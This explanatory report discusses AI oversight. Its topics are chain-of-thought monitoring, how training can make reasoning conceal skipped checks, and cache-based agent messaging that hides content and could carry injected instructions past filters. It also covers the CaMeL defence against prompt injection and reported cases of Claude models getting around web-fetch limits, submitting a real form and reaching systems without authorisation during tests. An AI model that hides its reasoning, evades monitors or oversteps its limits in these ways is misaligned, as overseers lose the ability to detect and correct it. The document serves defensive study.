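Written reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes it doesn't have to be. A monitor only needs to identify particular aspects of what the model does, such as whether an action will cause harm. Suppose the email assistant's planner writes that a bill exceeds the €500 limit, so it will split the payment in two. A monitor can stop the payment even if that sentence leaves out most of the computation behind the decision.

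### Rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning

If developers penalise a model for what its reasoning reveals, they may teach it to hide things. Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training can make the reasoning misleading even when developers judge only the final output.

One comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Suppose a model writes reasoning *r* and then an output *a*, which earns a reward *R*(*a*). In the simplest method, training changes each weight *w* in proportion to

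*R*(*a*) · [∂log *p*(*r*)/∂*w* + ∂log *p*(*a*|*r*)/∂*w*]

where *p*(*r*) is the probability of the reasoning and *p*(*a*|*r*) is the probability of the output given that reasoning. The reward depends only on the output, but the ∂log *p*(*r*) term makes the reasoning that led to a rewarded output more likely too.

For example, suppose the planner often skips its check for duplicate bills, and the developer penalises it whenever its final report discloses this. In half of these runs, the planner's reasoning mentions the skipped check, and the report then discloses it 60% of the time. In the other half, the reasoning doesn't mention it, and the report discloses it 10% of the time. The planner therefore avoids the penalty in 90% of runs when its reasoning omits the skipped check, compared with 40% when its reasoning mentions it, so training makes the omission more common. The planner can still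 skip the check as often as before, but a monitor that reads its reasoning will detect this less often.

The other way is more direct. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the report, so a model that learns to omit incriminating information from its reports may start to omit it from its reasoning too.

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem. To stop habits carrying over, they had one model write the reasoning and another write the output. To correct credit assignment, they applied the penalty only to the output text, which removes the ∂log *p*(*r*) term for that penalty. They report that these remedies gave a better combination of monitorable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training.

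Separating the models would not be enough if the penalty still trained the reasoning model. That model would learn to avoid the penalty by leaving things unsaid, just as concept predictors learn to leak information when developers train them on the final answer. An overseer also has to know what else the answering model receives. If that model receives only the reasoning, everything that affects its answer has to be in the text, whether stated openly or encoded. If it also receives the original question, it can ignore the reasoning and work out the answer itself.

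### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker signal

Models' written reasoning may reveal less as they improve, even if nobody trains them to reason silently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

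OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, because a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so. But the first trend comes from the ordinary process of improving models, so developers can't avoid it just by being careful with rewards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that, in tests of frontier models, several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening.

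It would be a larger change if models stopped reasoning in words and instead passed vectors (lists of numbers) from one step to the next. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether such models will replace those that reason in words.

All this makes the messages between separate components more important. A planner that works out its whole schedule without writing anything still has to send the payer an order that an overseer can read. The order won't show why the planner chose that payment, but it will show the payee and the amount. This advantage lasts only while the components exchange something people can read.

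### Exchanging caches instead of text

As a language model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer in its KV cache. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to take information from them. When one model sends another a written message, it has to turn what is in its cache into words, one token at a time, and the other model has to build a new cache from those words.

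Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, skipped the words. In their method, a "sharer" and a "receiver" both read the same question. A small network called a fuser then adjusts the receiver's cache using the sharer's. For each layer *n*, the receiver's new cache is

*C*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*C*ₙ, *S*ₘ)

where *C*ₙ is its original cache, *S*ₘ is the sharer's cache at the matching layer, and *F*ₙ is the fuser. A gate in the fuser can switch off the exchange at layers where it doesn't help. The researchers left both language models unchanged and trained only the fusers, on 500,000 examples. The table shows results for two models with about half a billion weights each. In the text version, the sharer wrote an analysis of the question, which the receiver read before answering.

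| Test | Receiver alone | With text | With cache | Time, text | Time, cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5% | 41.0% | 42.9% | 1.52 s | 0.40 s |
| OpenBookQA (reasoning from facts) | 39.2% | 44.0% | 52.6% | 0.81 s | 0.30 s |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 41.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% | 1.00 s | 0.36 s |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 32.0% | 35.9% | 41.8% | 1.51 s | 0.34 s |

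On average, exchanging caches was 5.4 points more accurate than exchanging text. With two other models as the sharer, the advantage was 4.2 and 3.1 points. Exchanging caches was also faster because the sharer did not have to write text. On the general knowledge test, writing took 1.3 of the text version's 1.6 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence against text than it seems, because the fusers were trained for their job while the models that exchanged text were only prompted. Fu and colleagues also paired the receiver with a copy of itself, which added no knowledge. This pairing scored 46.4% on average, compared with 48.0% for two different models joined by a fuser, 42.6% for text and 37.0% for the receiver alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trained fuser and the extra processing, not from knowledge that text had failed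 to convey. Larger receivers also gained less. The gain in speed is harder to dismiss, because writing messages always takes time.

Later methods need fewer computing resources and can be used more widely. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that the earlier method requires both models to have read the same text, which agents with different jobs usually haven't. Their adapter sends a summary of what the other model lacks. In early experiments with different texts, it raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23% and was 8.5 times faster than writing messages. One version took up 13 megabytes, while the earlier fuser took up 956. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained adapter and takes a weighted average of the two models' caches. But it works only if the caches have the same dimensions, and the tests used models that divide text into tokens the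 same way.

If these methods work on large models, developers will have a commercial reason to adopt them. Overseers could then no longer read the messages, search old ones after an incident, or paraphrase them to look for a code. They could train a network to translate caches into words, but they might need a new one for each model. The translation would also show what a cache contains, which may not be what the receiver uses. Asking the sharer to write an explanation as well would remove most of the speed gain, and the receiver would still act on the cache rather than the explanation.

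Fu and colleagues list "limiting content exposure" as a possible benefit of their method, because models could work together without revealing private text. The same feature would keep a household from seeing what its assistant's reader sent to its planner. It would also let more of an attack through, because a cache built from a malicious email could carry the attacker's instruction from the reader to the planner in a form that no filter for suspicious words would recognise.

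### A planner that never reads the email

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but a model that resists most of them may still fail when an attacker finds the right wording. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind assume that some attacks will fool the model and propose CaMeL to limit what those attacks can achieve.

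CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts fit together. If a householder asks the email assistant to pay this month's electricity bill, the design works like this:

1. The planner sees the request but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the bill, gets the payee and amount from it, and makes the payment.
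2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The reader receives the email and returns the payee and amount in a fixed format. It has no tools, so it can't search the inbox or pay anyone.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the developer has written, and allows or refuses the payment.

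An email that tells the assistant to send €400 to a stranger can't add a step to the planner's program, because the planner has already written it. As in the original three-part assistant, the attacker may still get the reader to return a false payee. Here the label stops the payment, because it shows that the account number came from an email, and the rule forbids payments to untrusted payees.

The operating-system boundaries that seL4 enforces determine which programs may use the network or the bank connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these boundaries are not enough for an assistant, because an attacker can still get an assistant that is allowed to send email to send private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL checks each tool call, taking into account where the data came from. It treats the language model as a black box, so it works with models whose internals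 the developer can't inspect.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a guarantee for designs of this kind, called noninterference. Let *T*(*q*, *E*) be all the values labelled as trusted when the assistant handles request *q* with email *E*. Then for any other email *E*′,

*T*(*q*, *E*) = *T*(*q*, *E*′)

Nothing an attacker writes in an email can change a trusted value. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant sends a message to an address it finds in an email. An attacker can change the address, which keeps its untrusted label, but not the message's subject or body.

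This is stronger than what developers can usually prove about a system that contains a neural network. An assume-guarantee proof that the assistant pays the right bill would need an assumption about how accurately the reader works. The noninterference proof holds even if the attacker controls everything the reader returns, so it needs no such assumption. It also proves less, since it doesn't show that the payment is correct.

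### What the protection costs

Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss in capability is therefore 7 percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do.

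Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because a planner that can't read the email can't adapt to it. If the householder says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the planner has to write a program without knowing whether the landlord wants a payment, a signature or a visit from a plumber. An assistant that read the email first could handle the request, but it could also follow an attacker's instructions in it.

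The rules can prevent more useful work than the separation does. One of the rules in *CaMeLoT* bars any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the email assistant from paying any bill, because the amount is always in an email. The developer could instead require the payee's account number to come from the household's approved list and let the email supply an amount up to €500. An attacker could then change the amount, but the money would go to an approved supplier, who could refund it.

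CaMeL makes its checks at the moment a tool is used, so a long task may fail at the last step after using a lot of computation. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as that every support ticket opened must eventually be closed. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before anything runs. They convert the planner's program into a diagram of all the orders in which its steps could happen, and a standard verification tool tests the diagram against rules written in temporal logic. A rule against paying before checking for duplicates would look like this:

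**A**[¬*pay* **U** *check*]

It means that on all possible paths (**A**), no payment happens until (**U**) a check has happened. If the program breaks the rule, the tool produces an example of the violation, which the planner uses to write a better program. The method assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the method can verify a broad range of such rules while keeping the protections CaMeL applies during a run.

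### What rules on data cannot catch

A rule about where data came from doesn't show whether the data is true. If an attacker takes over a real supplier's email account and sends a bill for €90 of work that never happened, the assistant will pay it because the payee is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. An attacker can also deceive the householder. If a convincing email claims that the electricity company has changed banks, the reader may repeat the claim in its summary, and the householder may add the new account to the approved list. Every later payment to that account will then be labelled as trusted.

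The planner can also make mistakes without an attacker. It might misunderstand the request and pay last month's bill again, or write a program that pays every reminder. The rules still apply to a bad plan, so they prevent an outsized payment or one to a stranger. But a wrong plan that breaks no rule will go ahead, and the developer can write rules only for mistakes someone has anticipated. CaMeL's planner also treats whatever the user types as trusted input, so a householder who pastes in a suspicious email to ask what to do about it exposes the planner to the attacker's words.

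Other weaknesses come from how developers implement the design. The planner writes its program in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that some features of that language make it hard to guarantee how information flows. For example, an error can change which steps run next, so an email that causes an error may affect what the program does even though no untrusted value has reached a forbidden place.

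Labels also work best on separate values such as a payee or an amount. If the reader sent the planner a cache, the interpreter could not identify which numbers in the cache came from the attacker's sentence. It would have to label the whole cache and everything the planner then wrote as untrusted, and the rules would block every payment. A developer who replaces text with caches to save a second may therefore lose both this kind of containment and the ability to read the messages.

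### Instructions and enforced limits

In CaMeL, the interpreter makes the payments, so neither model can bypass the rules by ignoring them. Many developers instead state a limit in the prompt, such as "never pay anyone who isn't on the list", but this works only if the model follows the instruction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how the two can differ. The company found cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

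The website accepted the form, so only the model's judgement about what was appropriate could have prevented it. The limits on the fetching tool were technical, but Claude still found a way around them. Such limits can fail if they check something other than what the developer cares about. For example, a filter that checks a web address as written may not detect where a shortened link leads.

A boundary can also be stated without being in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The false statement may have made matters worse, because a model that believes its targets are simulated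 has less reason to hold back. Finding these cases was slow. A search of about 141,000 records found three of them. A later search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious, apart from a fourth that the company had already identified.

Boundaries that developers had set up correctly seem to have held better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a review of recent tests run inside the company's sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The review found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside, although models did use configuration mistakes. This evidence is limited because automated monitors did the reviewing and could have missed an escape. The company has also added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and blocks them before they run.

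*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings. The company said that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026). Removing web access prevents a model from submitting a form to a real website, regardless of what it has learned.

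Cutting the connection also makes tests less realistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a security test because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. The email assistant's developer is less free to cut connections, because the assistant needs access to the bank to pay bills.

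The developer can test each limit without relying on the model. An ordinary program running in the payer's place can try to pay a stranger, exceed €500 and open an outside website. If any attempt succeeds, that limit exists only as an instruction to the model. The developer should repeat the test after every configuration change, because a single configuration error connected Claude to the internet.
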